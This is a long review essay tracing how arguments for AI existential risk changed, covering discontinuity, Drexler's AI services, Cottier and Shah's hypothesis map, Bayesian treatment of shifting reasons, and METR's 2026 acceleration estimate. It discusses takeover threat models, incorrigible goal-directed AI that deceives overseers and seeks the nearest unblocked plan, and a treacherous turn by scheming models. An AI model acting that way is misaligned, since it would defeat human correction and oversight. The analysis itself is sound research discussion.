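Adamczewski described three attitudes among longtermists, who prioritize effects on the far future. Some work on AI because of arguments that depend on a discontinuity, which they think is probable. Some rely on arguments that don't depend on one. Others care about the possibility of a discontinuity but would not change their minds if it became less likely, because they see no other plausible way to affect the long-term future. He added that many people were probably somewhere in between.

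A reader thought Adamczewski had missed a common position, that a discontinuity is unlikely but still likely enough to prepare for. Suppose someone puts the chance of a discontinuity at 10 percent, and the chance that it would then lead to catastrophe at 20 percent. The risk is 2 percent, which many people would think worth devoting a career to reducing. If new evidence lowered the chance of a discontinuity to 0.1 percent, the risk would fall to 0.02 percent, and the same person, who never expected a discontinuity, might reasonably switch to preventing pandemics. The reader acknowledged that Adamczewski might have meant "plausible" when he wrote "probable".

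A researcher who says a discontinuity is unlikely has not necessarily given up the classic argument, and some researchers later denied that their assumptions had changed at all. To find out whether a researcher's view had shifted, one would have to ask what they would do if they ruled out a discontinuity.

Adamczewski asked people in the field to say which arguments actually motivated them. He thought the answers would affect which safety work was most useful and how much money AI should receive compared with other causes. They would also help in discussions with sceptics and sympathetic outsiders. For instance, an economist who has refuted the argument about a sudden jump may think they have refuted the whole case, even if the researcher they are talking to never relied on that argument.

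Speaking for himself, Shah said he was motivated most by the broad idea that AI will have a very large impact and that it is worth working to make that impact positive. He considered gradual failures of alignment a particularly important part of this, and said his work did not really address misuse, war or value erosion.

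## Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's map of disputed hypotheses, August 2019

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) diagrams how fifteen disputed hypotheses bear on one another, whereas Adamczewski had asked which arguments needed one assumption, discontinuity. Cottier and Shah thought recent talks and posts had made the separate arguments clearer, but that hardly anyone had explained why a person should favour one over another. They were looking for cruxes, the beliefs a disagreement depends on.

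A list such as Dai's numbers each item separately, even when several share a cause. In a diagram, a shared assumption can appear once, with arrows to everything it affects, so a reader who changes their mind about it can see what else to reconsider. Ngo had complained in January that nobody had made clear which assumptions the arguments shared, and Cottier and Shah's diagram showed some of them.

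### How to read the diagram

Each hypothesis is a question in a box. Arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" lead from it to other hypotheses, to problems and scenarios, and to approaches for dealing with them. "Defer" is for people who think a question is too unclear to answer yet. Some researchers, for example, would not say whether AGI will be an agent until the field has a better idea of what an agent is.

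The arrows stand for evidence, not logical implication. Some have a reason written beside them, and Cottier and Shah warned readers not to follow an arrow if they disagreed with the reason. Their written commentary describes these connections, among others:

| Question | What a yes favours | What a no favours |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first AGI behave like a single goal-directed agent? | A superintelligence that resists correction, and so a need for near proof-level safety | Many separate AI services |
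| Will capability jump, on the way to AGI or after it? | Fewer chances to correct course | Fixing errors as they appear |
| Can today's machine learning methods reach AGI? | Safety research on those methods | Foundational research, which tries to clear up basic concepts such as agency |
| Do AI systems that accept correction tend to become better aligned? | Fixing errors as they appear | A need for near proof-level safety |

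It is hard to calculate probabilities from a map like this, because an arrow marked "Yes" doesn't give any of the conditional probabilities required. A box with two yes-or-no questions leading into it needs four of them, and a box with five needs 32. In October 2021 a reader began rebuilding the map in a program for belief networks, which calculate the probability of each box from the boxes leading to it. The reader paused before assigning any numbers, uneasy about reworking someone else's map without asking.

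The same reader noticed that some arrows were missing. For instance, no arrow connected AI services with correcting mistakes, though good services should make mistakes easier to correct. One author had already told another reader that the diagram had a "clutter budget", so it included only connections that were strong enough. A missing arrow is therefore only weak evidence that two ideas are unrelated.

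### One agent or many services

Cottier and Shah defined AGI as a system, not necessarily an agent, that at least matches any human at almost every economically relevant mental task. If the first AGI behaves like a single agent with goals of unlimited scope, their map leads to "incorrigible goal-directed superintelligence", a machine that pursues its own goal and resists correction. This also makes "inconspicuous failure" more likely, meaning a catastrophe that is overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. If people block one harmful plan, such an agent looks for the nearest plan they have not blocked, and it may have reason to deceive them. Ordinary testing would then be inadequate, and developers would need something close to a proof that the system is aligned. Cottier and Shah associated this view most closely with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

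The other answer leads to comprehensive AI services. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that researchers had modelled advanced AI too closely on a human mind. His alternative runs as follows:

1. AI can gradually automate any human task.
2. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI can gradually automate those as well.
3. These tasks are loosely connected. Designing a training algorithm, building a benchmark and designing a chip are different jobs, and none requires a system that can do everything.
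4. As AI takes over more of them, research accelerates. An intelligence explosion could follow without any system rewriting itself.
5. One of the resulting services is the development of new services. The whole collection can therefore come to do anything people ask of it, even though no single part can.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superb AI translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. Training it harder for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on that task rather than give it plans for the world. He also separates learning from competence. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert, and developers can likewise release a fixed version of an AI system that does its job without changing itself.

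Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to dispute the argument that intelligent machines will seek power. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with the goal of finishing a small job on time with limited resources. Gathering power would make a system worse at such a job. Drexler still expected the human organisations using AI services to pursue power, and thought some AI agents might too.

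People might build powerful agents anyway. Drexler thought they had remarkably little incentive to, because anyone able to build a self-transforming agent could more easily build services that do the same work. Critics replied that a single integrated system would eventually outperform a collection of modules. Cottier and Shah gave evidence on both sides. Modules gain from specialisation but lose time sharing information, and each may be poorly suited to the others' needs. Human workers specialise, though perhaps only because their brains are limited. But human minds seem more integrated than modular, and machine learning researchers had recently done well by training whole systems end to end. Developers have since built single models that handle a very wide range of tasks, which favours the critics, although developers still release those models as fixed versions, much as Drexler described.

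Agents could also appear without anyone choosing to build them. The map has boxes for mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system with its own goal, and for "convergent rationality", David Krueger's name for the idea that any sufficiently capable AI system ends up reasoning like an agent. Suppose someone puts the chance that developers deliberately build a powerful agent at 40 percent, and the chance that one arises by accident if they don't at 30 percent. The overall chance of a powerful agent is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58 percent. If Drexler persuaded this person that nobody would build an agent on purpose, the chance would still be 30 percent. Drexler acknowledged this gap and asked for research into how competitive pressures might produce strategic behaviour in systems that nobody designed as agents.

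If services come first, the map leads to a box called "context for AGI more secure". Drexler reasoned that a world with superintelligent security services could restrain a dangerous agent that arrived later. He did not think that world would be safe in other respects, and he expected criminal use, military instability and economic disruption to come sooner than people assumed.

He was more hopeful that people would stay in charge of important decisions. Competition may force them to give AI control of fast tactical choices in markets and battles, but strategic choices allow more time, and people can evaluate the advice. That last claim is the weakest part of his case, because Christiano's gradual scenarios begin when people can no longer evaluate the advice. People who approve plans they don't understand have little control over the outcome, whether the plans come from one agent or a hundred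 services.

### A jump in capability

The map has one box for a discontinuity on the way to AGI and another for a discontinuity after it. Cottier and Shah credited Garfinkel with showing why the distinction matters. They thought a jump before AGI would most likely come from a new algorithm, a new architecture or a sudden increase in resources, and a jump afterwards from AI improving itself. A long record of smooth progress by human researchers is evidence against a jump before AGI, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does the research.

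Cottier and Shah's map includes the question of whether one self-improving system is more likely than automated research spread across many systems. Drexler saw no obvious limit to how fast such distributed research could go, so people might have very little time even though no system would leap ahead of the rest. He proposed letting basic research run fast while people guided and tested the applications separately. He argued that this need not slow developers down, because guidance is part of making a product do what customers want. That argument is less plausible for faults customers don't notice than for those they do.

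A jump in either place matters mainly because it leaves fewer chances to correct mistakes. This affects the hope that AI can be corrigible. Cottier and Shah used the term broadly, for a system that tries to help its overseer, keeps learning what the overseer wants, and makes sure that any system it builds is aligned too. If there is a "broad basin" around this behaviour, small errors shrink over time, as a marble released near the bottom of a bowl rolls back to the centre. Researchers at the practical extreme would find out whether this holds by running experiments and fixing errors as they went. That takes many rounds of trial and error, so they have to assume there will be no jump. Researchers at the theoretical extreme want a mathematical theory of preferences before they rely on corrigibility at all.

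The map also contains "creeping failure", a box for gradual catastrophes like those Christiano described. Someone who expects gradual change instead of a jump therefore still faces the risk of a different kind of failure, though with more time to prevent it.

A reader pointed out that the map covers how easily people could correct course but has no hypothesis about whether AI researchers would fix problems properly or merely patch them. One of the authors agreed that this was a crux.

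### The premises they left out

Cottier and Shah omitted some premises that they considered important but apparently uncontroversial among AI safety researchers. They gave four examples:

- **Orthogonality:** Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and goals.
- **Complexity of value:** no short description captures everything people care about.
- **Goodhart's Curse:** a system that optimises hard for an imperfect measure of value tends to find the cases where the measure is wrong.
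- **Deployment:** people will use AI in settings where a failure could be catastrophic.

Garfinkel accepted orthogonality as a claim about possible minds but denied that it shows much about the minds developers will produce. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, which also reviews Drexler's model, uses a similar distinction from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. He separates the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the further claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it.

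The map makes it hard to dispute that goal-directed agents would acquire power, because Cottier and Shah described goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that carries over to new circumstances and acquires power and resources. Someone who expects AI agents that plan well but don't seek power would have to answer "no" to the question about a goal-directed agent, and that answer leads to Drexler's AI services, which the person may not expect either.

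Complexity of value was more openly disputed. Garfinkel had already doubted in 2018 that human preferences are too subtle for machines to learn. He could accept that values are complex and still deny that this makes AI dangerous.

Goodhart's Curse is also safe in a mild form and contestable in a strong one. Let the measured value U of an option be its true value V plus an error, and suppose that the true value and the error are independent, follow normal distributions centred on zero, and have the same spread. Then

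E(V | U = u) = u / 2

An option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, so whoever picks the top-scoring option will be disappointed. But a higher score still means a higher true value, so optimising harder still helps. A catastrophe requires the measure to go badly wrong at the extremes, as in Yudkowsky's smile-recogniser example. Garfinkel expected developers to notice a bad measure long before a system reached such extremes.

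Garfinkel's objection to the premise about deployment was also indirect. He doubted that people would release a system they knew to be murderous, not that they would give AI important work. His objections do not refute the modest forms of the four premises, but they show that the use of those premises was disputed. Garfinkel commented on a draft of Cottier and Shah's map, but his long interview came out almost a year after the map.

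### Shah's review of the field

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, posted in January 2020, covered much of the same ground in prose. He selected from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. He thought of the material as a graph connecting closely related articles, and ordered it to bring out those connections. He left out authors' names so that readers could judge the ideas without relying on their trust in whoever had proposed them.

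The review begins with the argument that powerful AI systems will be agents that maximise expected utility. Shah notes that the mathematics alone doesn't establish this, and that the case for goal-directed AI rests on intuitions and conceptual arguments, which he still finds quite strong. He then presents Drexler's model as the main challenge, and sorts the remaining work into arguments for and against AI risk.

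The arguments for risk include Dai's worry that AGI could lock in philosophical mistakes, the possibility that AI outcompetes people economically, and Christiano's two gradual scenarios. Shah linked to several lists of such arguments, including *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, and to Adamczewski's account. He found it unclear whether an outsider should take so many arguments as evidence for or against the risk.

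The arguments against AI risk include the claim from Garfinkel's talk that people could have done little to influence the effects of electricity before it was common. They also include the views of researchers who expect the problem to be solved by default, and a post asking why complex and fragile values must lead to high risk. The diagram Shah had made with Cottier is instead listed with the summaries under "field building".

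Dai had called the ways a catastrophe could happen "disjunctive," and Shah also observed that there are disjunctive reasons to expect no catastrophe. There may be no problem to solve, researchers may solve it after early warnings, or people may agree not to build unaligned AI. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of holding, the chance that none would hold would be one in eight. They are probably not independent, though, because a system that hides its faults would remove the early warnings, and without warnings people have less reason to make such an agreement.

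Shah replaced "slow or fast" takeoff with "continuous or discontinuous" takeoff. He described one test of the difference, which is whether the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A continuous takeoff can still be very fast, because doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, and the world economy normally takes decades to double.

The main argument Shah reported for continuity was that many people already work hard on anything valuable, so effort is unlikely to rise suddenly. The computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than tenfold a year, but this too was a steady trend. One argument for a jump was that AI needs a single correct architecture and will leap ahead once somebody finds it, though birds and primates evolved different neural architectures that both work well.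 Another was that AI systems might merge their goals and so cooperate far better than people in a company can. Shah wrote that nobody had yet given a compelling reply to the case for continuity, but that many researchers still disagreed with it. He thought it would probably be better for safety to measure takeoff by how much work people can do while it happens than by calendar time.

Despite these disputes, Shah found general agreement on a shorter argument. Superhuman agents would not have to treat people well, just as people do not have to treat gorillas well. Anyone who expects good treatment from such agents should have a good technical reason, and nobody has one yet. The argument does not depend on a discontinuity in AI progress or on a particular account of how goals go wrong. It does assume that the superhuman systems are agents, so Drexler could accept every step and reply that people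 need not build such agents.

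## Whether the field had really changed its reasons

Ngo and Adamczewski had both described a shift in the arguments for AI risk. The philosopher William MacAskill put the claim more strongly in a January 2020 interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), saying that "many of the most prominent people are no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". His examples were Paul Christiano, who expected AI systems with slightly wrong goals to gain power gradually, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had come to worry about inner misalignment.

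MacAskill thought opinion was split and had no idea how many people held which view. He disagreed when Wiblin described the new arguments as completely unrelated to the old ones. He complained mainly about the standard of evidence. *Superintelligence* had about four pages on deep learning, he said, and Christiano's alternative amounted to "a couple of blog posts from a single person". He had not minded thin arguments in 2014, when about a dozen people worked on the problem, but by 2020 the field was spending far more. He added that he was criticising the published arguments, and that better ones might exist.

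Wiblin answered that people who think about a technology as big as machine intelligence will imagine many ways it could change the world, and some of them will be right. MacAskill replied that electricity and steel were enormously important too, but steel is not an existential risk. He had put a lot of weight on one argument for treating AI differently, and if it failed, he wanted a new one, properly laid out. That is a fair demand, but it leaves open whether the old argument had failed and how much of it remained in the new ones.

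### Martin's reply

Sammy Martin answered MacAskill directly in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, arguing that researchers had lost confidence in a discontinuity and otherwise kept their basic assumptions. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system that outdid people at every relevant task could also improve AI, and progress would then be very fast.
2. In 2020, AI was only slightly able to speed up its own development.
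3. The pace therefore has to rise somewhere between those two points. The old and new arguments disagree about whether it rises suddenly or steadily.

Christiano accepted the first step. He had told 80,000 Hours that alignment researchers roughly agreed progress would have exploded by the time anyone built human-level AI. Unlike the others, he expected the world to change a great deal before then.

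Martin compared three older technologies to show what a jump would require. Guns started out worse than crossbows and improved through many small inventions. Powered flight arrived suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons also arrived suddenly, because a chain reaction does not start until every component works. AI is too valuable to be neglected as flight was, so anyone who expects a jump has to argue that AI resembles nuclear weapons.

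Martin thought this depended on whether general intelligence has a last missing piece. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had listed four abilities that AI lacked: understanding language as people do, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action, and managing its own mental activity. Martin suggested that Christiano would expect a system with three of these abilities to be fairly capable, while MIRI would expect it to fall far short of a system with all four. Language models acquired much of the first ability well before the others and were immediately useful, which fits Christiano's view better.

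### Growth with a jump and without one

A toy model shows the difference between a discontinuity and fast, continuous growth. Let x be AI capability, with human level at 1. Both versions start at 0.05 and grow by 5 percent a year at first. In the version without a jump, growth is hyperbolic:

dx/dt = x², so x = 1/(T − t), with T = 20 years

The growth rate, (dx/dt)/x, is equal to x, so it climbs steadily as capability does. In the other version, the growth rate stays at 5 percent until AI reaches human level and then jumps:

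dx/dt = 0.05x while x is below 1, and dx/dt = x² afterwards

| Capability | Year reached, no jump | Yearly growth rate, no jump | Year reached, with jump | Yearly growth rate, with jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 13.9 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 20% | 27.7 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 50% | 46.1 | 5% |
| 1 | 19 | 100% | 59.9 | jumps from 5% to 100% |
| 2 | 19.5 | 200% | 60.4 | 200% |
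| 10 | 19.9 | 1,000% | 60.8 | 1,000% |

Above human level the two versions are the same, and capability rises tenfold in under eleven months. Below it they look very different. Without a jump, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and people can watch the growth rate rise for years. With a jump, the growth rate gives no sign in nearly 60 years of what is about to happen. (The equation gives an infinite capability in year 20, so real growth would have to run into limits before that.)

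The model also shows that continuous progress need not be slow. In this example, steady acceleration brings human-level AI about 41 years sooner than a jump does. Martin made the same point more generally: if AI helps with research before it reaches human level, getting there takes less time. The last stretch, from half of human level to human level, takes one year without a jump and almost fourteen with one. Someone who stops believing in a discontinuity can therefore expect more warning from the trend, but may have less time before human-level AI arrives.

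Martin thought a jump would ruin any plan in which weaker AI systems supervise slightly stronger ones, because the gap between them would be too large. This is true of a jump in capability, but less clearly true of a jump in the growth rate, which Martin also counted as a discontinuity. In the toy model, capability passes through every intermediate level even when the growth rate jumps, so supervision would fail only if developers had too little time at each level.

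One of Martin's readers doubted that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous change describes anything real. The reader argued that everything is continuous if examined closely enough, and that on an evolutionary timescale the step from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instant. Martin answered that the useful question is whether events continue an existing trend, which makes the distinction better suited to predicting than to explaining the past.

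Another reader imagined AI's research ability rising from almost nothing to superhuman within a year, with only a few months spent between the level of an intern and that of a team of top researchers. How strange the world became before AI passed that level would depend on which jobs AI had already taken over, and on whether an AI teacher is easier to build than an AI researcher. Someone else added that a research group might well use AI on its own work first, since its programmers know that work and need no marketing or product design. This is a good objection to the hope that everybody will have warning if progress is gradual, because the early acceleration could happen inside a laboratory.

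### Whose reasons changed

In the discussion under his January 2019 list, Ngo described four changes that he thought had taken place over the previous decade:

- Researchers worried much more about the target loading problem.
- They paid less attention to self-improvement and more to what happens as hardware grows, and more of them expected a slow takeoff.
- They considered prosaic alignment more important and easier to work on.
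- Several had criticised the idea that a rational AI must maximise a utility function.

Ngo offered three explanations. Newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments, disagreed with them, and formed their own views. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or readers might have misunderstood the proponents, who might also have stressed some of their beliefs more than others, so that only the emphasis had changed. He would have been surprised if any one explanation accounted for most of the change in all four cases. As a newcomer himself, he asked others to correct him.

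Wei Dai, who had been there, replied that several of the supposedly new arguments were old:

- Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" was an early proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Dai thought it clearly took the human safety problem into account.
- In Yudkowsky's still earlier "SysOp Scenario", an AI would in effect replace the laws of physics with rules that removed some of the world's vulnerabilities.
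- Early researchers wanted a single AI in charge partly because they feared that competition between many systems would end badly, which is close to the prosaic alignment argument.

Dai's examples show that the ideas existed, but not how much weight anyone gave them. He acknowledged that people might not have written some of them up clearly or emphasised them as much as the danger from maximisers. So he and MacAskill could both be right, because the reasons early researchers held may have changed much less than the reasons in print.

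Another reader thought progress in machine learning had made self-improvement an unnecessary premise. If taking over the world requires five abilities instead of 500, people can build all five themselves and don't need an AI that improves itself to acquire them. On this account, researchers talked less about self-improvement because the argument no longer depended on it, which would make the case for concern stronger.

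A reader of Adamczewski's account suggested that the boundary of the group had moved. In 2010 there were surely people who thought the main danger from AI was bad people using it, but they weren't part of the AI safety community until later. Suppose, for example, that 80 of a community's 100 members are mainly worried about an intelligence explosion. Then 300 people join, and 30 of them share that worry. The share falls from 80 percent to 27.5 percent, though nobody has changed their mind.

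The best-documented individual cases support this picture. Christiano and Katja Grace already doubted Bostrom's account of takeoff in 2014, so the later popularity of the gradual arguments doesn't show that either of them had switched. Yudkowsky gave self-improvement a smaller role in 2017 but still expected capability to rise very fast. Garfinkel lost confidence in the classic argument, and he cut his estimate of the risk about tenfold. MacAskill had lowered his estimate of existential risk this century from 20 percent to 1 percent. None of them fits Garfinkel's description of justification drift, in which people keep a conclusion after losing their reason for it. But people who quietly swapped reasons would be unlikely to announce it, so these cases can't show that drift was rare.

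### How far a change of reasons should lower confidence

Ngo thought newcomers' disagreement and proponents' changes of mind would both be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai objected that even an important field would show some of each, so they should count as evidence only if there was more than expected. Ngo replied that the expected amount is not a special threshold. He had found more change than he had previously believed there was, and this lowered his opinion of the original arguments from superb to very good.

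Bayes' rule gives a way to settle this. In terms of odds, it states:

odds after = odds before × P(change | serious risk) / P(change | no serious risk)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer who has not yet looked at the history of the arguments is 60 percent confident that AI poses a serious risk, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The observer thinks a change of reasons as large as the one Ngo described had a 50 percent chance of happening if the risk is serious and a 75 percent chance if it is not. Learning that the change happened lowers the observer's odds to 1.5 × 0.5/0.75 = 1, which is 50 percent confidence.

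In this example the observer expected an important field to have an even chance of changing its reasons. Ngo was right that the change still lowers confidence, because it was more likely if the field was mistaken. If the reasons had stayed the same, the odds would have become 1.5 × 0.5/0.25 = 3, and confidence would have risen to 75 percent. Dai's caution applies to anyone who already knew the history when they arrived at 60 percent, because they have already counted the change and should not count it again. By the end of the exchange Dai agreed that someone who finds more change than they thought there had been should become less confident.

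The size of the effect depends heavily on which explanation is true:

| What the observer learns | Chance if the risk is serious | Chance if it is not | Confidence, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the emphasis changed | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Newcomers rejected the old argument and found others | 50% | 60% | 56% |
| The original proponents gave up the old argument | 20% | 40% | 43% |

With these numbers, a moved boundary or a wave of newcomers should hardly worry anyone, while a change of mind among the founders should.

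The same rule limits how far the change of reasons can lower an estimate of the risk. MacAskill went from 20 percent to 1 percent, which divides the odds by about 25. For the change of reasons to justify that drop alone, it would have to be 25 times as likely in a world without serious risk as in a world with it, so its chance of happening in a world with serious risk could be at most 4 percent. So low a chance is hard to believe for a young field thinking about an unprecedented technology. MacAskill explained his drop differently. He said he had simply adopted the 20 percent from the philosopher Toby Ord, and had reached 1 percent by starting afresh from the historical record and from how cautious people usually are with new technology.

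A change of reasons can also lower confidence more directly. An observer who was concerned mainly because of the old argument has less reason for concern if that argument turns out to be wrong, whether or not the change suggests motivated reasoning. This was MacAskill's main worry, and only examining the arguments can answer it.

### The return of self-improvement

The intelligence explosion later regained attention, including from MacAskill, who had doubted that this is an especially important time in history. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him about how to navigate an intelligence explosion, Wiblin asked about those doubts, and the site headed that part of the transcript "Will was wrong(ish)".

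The explosion MacAskill now had in mind differed from Yudkowsky's. In a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that AI might well go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years. Yudkowsky had once considered a transition taking days or seconds. MacAskill accepted rapid progress and the feedback loop but still saw no good argument for highly discontinuous progress. This is very nearly the position Martin had attributed to the field in 2020.

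*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that quotes MacAskill and several other critics of the book, asks why Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment would fail even if AI improved gradually. Shortly before, and independently of the book, MIRI had published a similar case in *The Problem*, which puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene aggressively. Part of its argument is that computers can pass human ability quickly, as they did in Go, where programs went in a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. It lists self-improvement as one of several reasons to expect the same of AI in general, alongside fast hardware and the ease of adding more of it.

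The other part concerns a threshold, the point at which AI becomes able to take over. According to MIRI, many alignment problems do not appear while AI is too weak to be dangerous, so developers must solve them on the "first critical try". The threshold does not require a discontinuity in progress. In the toy model it might lie at 1.5 times human level, and capability would cross it with or without a jump.

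The critics dispute how much people can learn before AI reaches that point. Christiano agreed that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but denied that earlier experiments and failures teach them nothing. MacAskill expected people to align AI slightly below human level and then use it to help align the next generation. Clara Collier, another reviewer, thought the book assumed that present systems are too unlike later ones for today's work to matter. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the claim about gradual progress requires failures that nobody could have observed in weaker models, however hard they looked.

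A reader defended the book with a version of the treacherous turn, arguing that earlier models may have been scheming all along and that the first one able to win will be the first to act. Someone else compared this with the space shuttle Challenger, where cold rubber seals either held back the hot gas or failed to. The post's author replied that such a failure is possible, but that near-certain doom needs every link in the chain to be well over 90 percent likely. The arithmetic supports this. Five links at 90 percent each give an overall probability of 59 percent, and an overall probability of 95 percent requires about 99 percent for each link. Christiano seems right that a threshold in what AI can do to people is enough to make the problem dangerous, but that MIRI's level of confidence also requires experience below the threshold to be almost useless.

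### Evidence from inside a laboratory

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate relevant to the dispute about self-improvement. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

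The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scores across all developers had risen 1.4 times faster. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) pointed out that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

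A faster trend does not by itself prove a feedback loop. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of revenue at frontier AI companies. Excluding Google's Gemini, their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, without either company having to grow faster. METR's main figure covers a single company, so it needs another explanation, and AI's help with research is a plausible one.

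METR's finding is about speed, but it also counts against the version of the toy model in which AI does not speed up progress until it reaches human level. Martin had predicted that AI able to accelerate research a little would come before AI able to accelerate it enormously. Months earlier, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) uses "threshold" in yet another sense. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, which the company set itself and which need not mark a change in the trend.

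Forecasters reacted within days. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz emphasised that METR had observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put it, things were already speeding up "on the order of a 2x speedup". ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the old feedback loop.)

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, sharply revised its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this as AI so good that a company would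 rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They forecast what they call an intelligence explosion, but the forecast does not rely on a discontinuity. Their simplest method, a straight-line extrapolation of the recent trend in "research taste" (the skill of choosing what to investigate), gives July or September 2027. A fuller model, in which automation speeds up further progress, gives February 2027, or later if the AI-driven speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

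Such forecasts are sensitive to those two speed-ups. If the growth rate follows 1/(T − t), as in the toy model, a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months implies that growth becomes infinite in about January 2028. If the November figure were 1.3, that date would move to late 2032. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecast, and Mowshowitz was writing about the same report, so the three are not independent evidence.

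Even so, this change of view differs from justification drift, because the forecasters were responding to a measurement that had surprised them, and they changed their dates along with their reasons. The change also weakens Garfinkel's hope for early warnings, because automated research in 2027 would leave developers very little time to act on them.

Someone could accept METR's figures and still doubt that AI will change the world as soon as these forecasts imply. People and organisations may adopt new technology slowly, which would limit AI's effects even if its capability kept rising fast. This objection applies whether or not capability jumps.

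Slow adoption holds back progress less inside an AI company, which can use its own models for research immediately. A more direct objection to the forecasts is that they go beyond what METR measured. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, whereas the AI Futures Project's simplest forecast depends on research taste, which is much harder to check. If research taste lags behind, Anthropic could keep doubling its pace on benchmarks and still need people to decide what is worth trying.

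## What the inventories covered and what they left out

Self-improvement had become a less influential argument by 2020, but by 2026 it was central to forecasts again. An inventory can therefore err by giving an argument too little space as well as by omitting it, and the table below distinguishes the two. "Full" means the argument has its own entry, heading or box, or a long discussion. "Partial" means it appears briefly or within another item, and "none" means it gets a passing mention at most. Garfinkel's column combines the 2018 talk with the 2020 interview and its slides, and Dai's includes additions up to the end of 2020.

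| Argument | Garfinkel | Ngo | Dai | Adamczewski | Cottier and Shah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unit of the inventory* | *Steps of a published case* | *Arguments* | *Causes* | *One premise and what depends on it* | *Disputed hypotheses* |
| Sudden takeover by one misaligned system | Full | Full | Partial | Full | Full |
| Training that instils the wrong goals | Partial | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
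| Gradual loss of control to misaligned systems | Partial | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Software faults and other accidents | Full | Partial | Full | None | None |
| Misuse by malicious people | None | Full | Partial | Full | None |
| A small group gaining lasting power | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial | None |
| War between great powers | Full | Partial | Partial | Full | None |
| Competition that erodes what people value | Full | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
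| Human moral and philosophical error | Partial | Full | Full | None | None |
| Conflict between AI systems | None | Partial | Full | None | None |
| Extreme suffering | None | Partial | Full | None | None |
| The general argument from large impacts | Full | Full | None | None | None |

The marks measure attention, not quality. Dai gets "full" for conflict between AI systems with a couple of one-line entries, while Ngo gets "partial" for a longer explanation within another argument.

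All five inventories deal with sudden takeover, wrong goals learned in training, gradual loss of control and competition. In the three rows about misaligned AI, 11 of 15 cells are "full", compared with only 15 of 45 in the other nine rows. Only Dai's list has separate entries for extreme suffering, conflict between AI systems and the concentration of power.

The inventories count such different units that their totals are hard to compare. Dai's list of 26 original causes is not four times as broad as Ngo's list of six arguments. Economic competition, for example, is one step in Ngo's prosaic alignment argument but contributes to several of Dai's numbered causes. Adamczewski treats value erosion from competition as a separate risk and asks whether it needs a discontinuity. In Cottier and Shah's commentary, competition helps to explain "creeping failure", in which the economic incentive outweighs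 the problem at each small step until people rely on a system that can suddenly collapse.

The kind of item an inventory lists also determines what it can include. Drexler's idea of AI services is mainly a reason to expect less danger from power-seeking agents, so it fits in a map of hypotheses but not in a list of causes of catastrophe.

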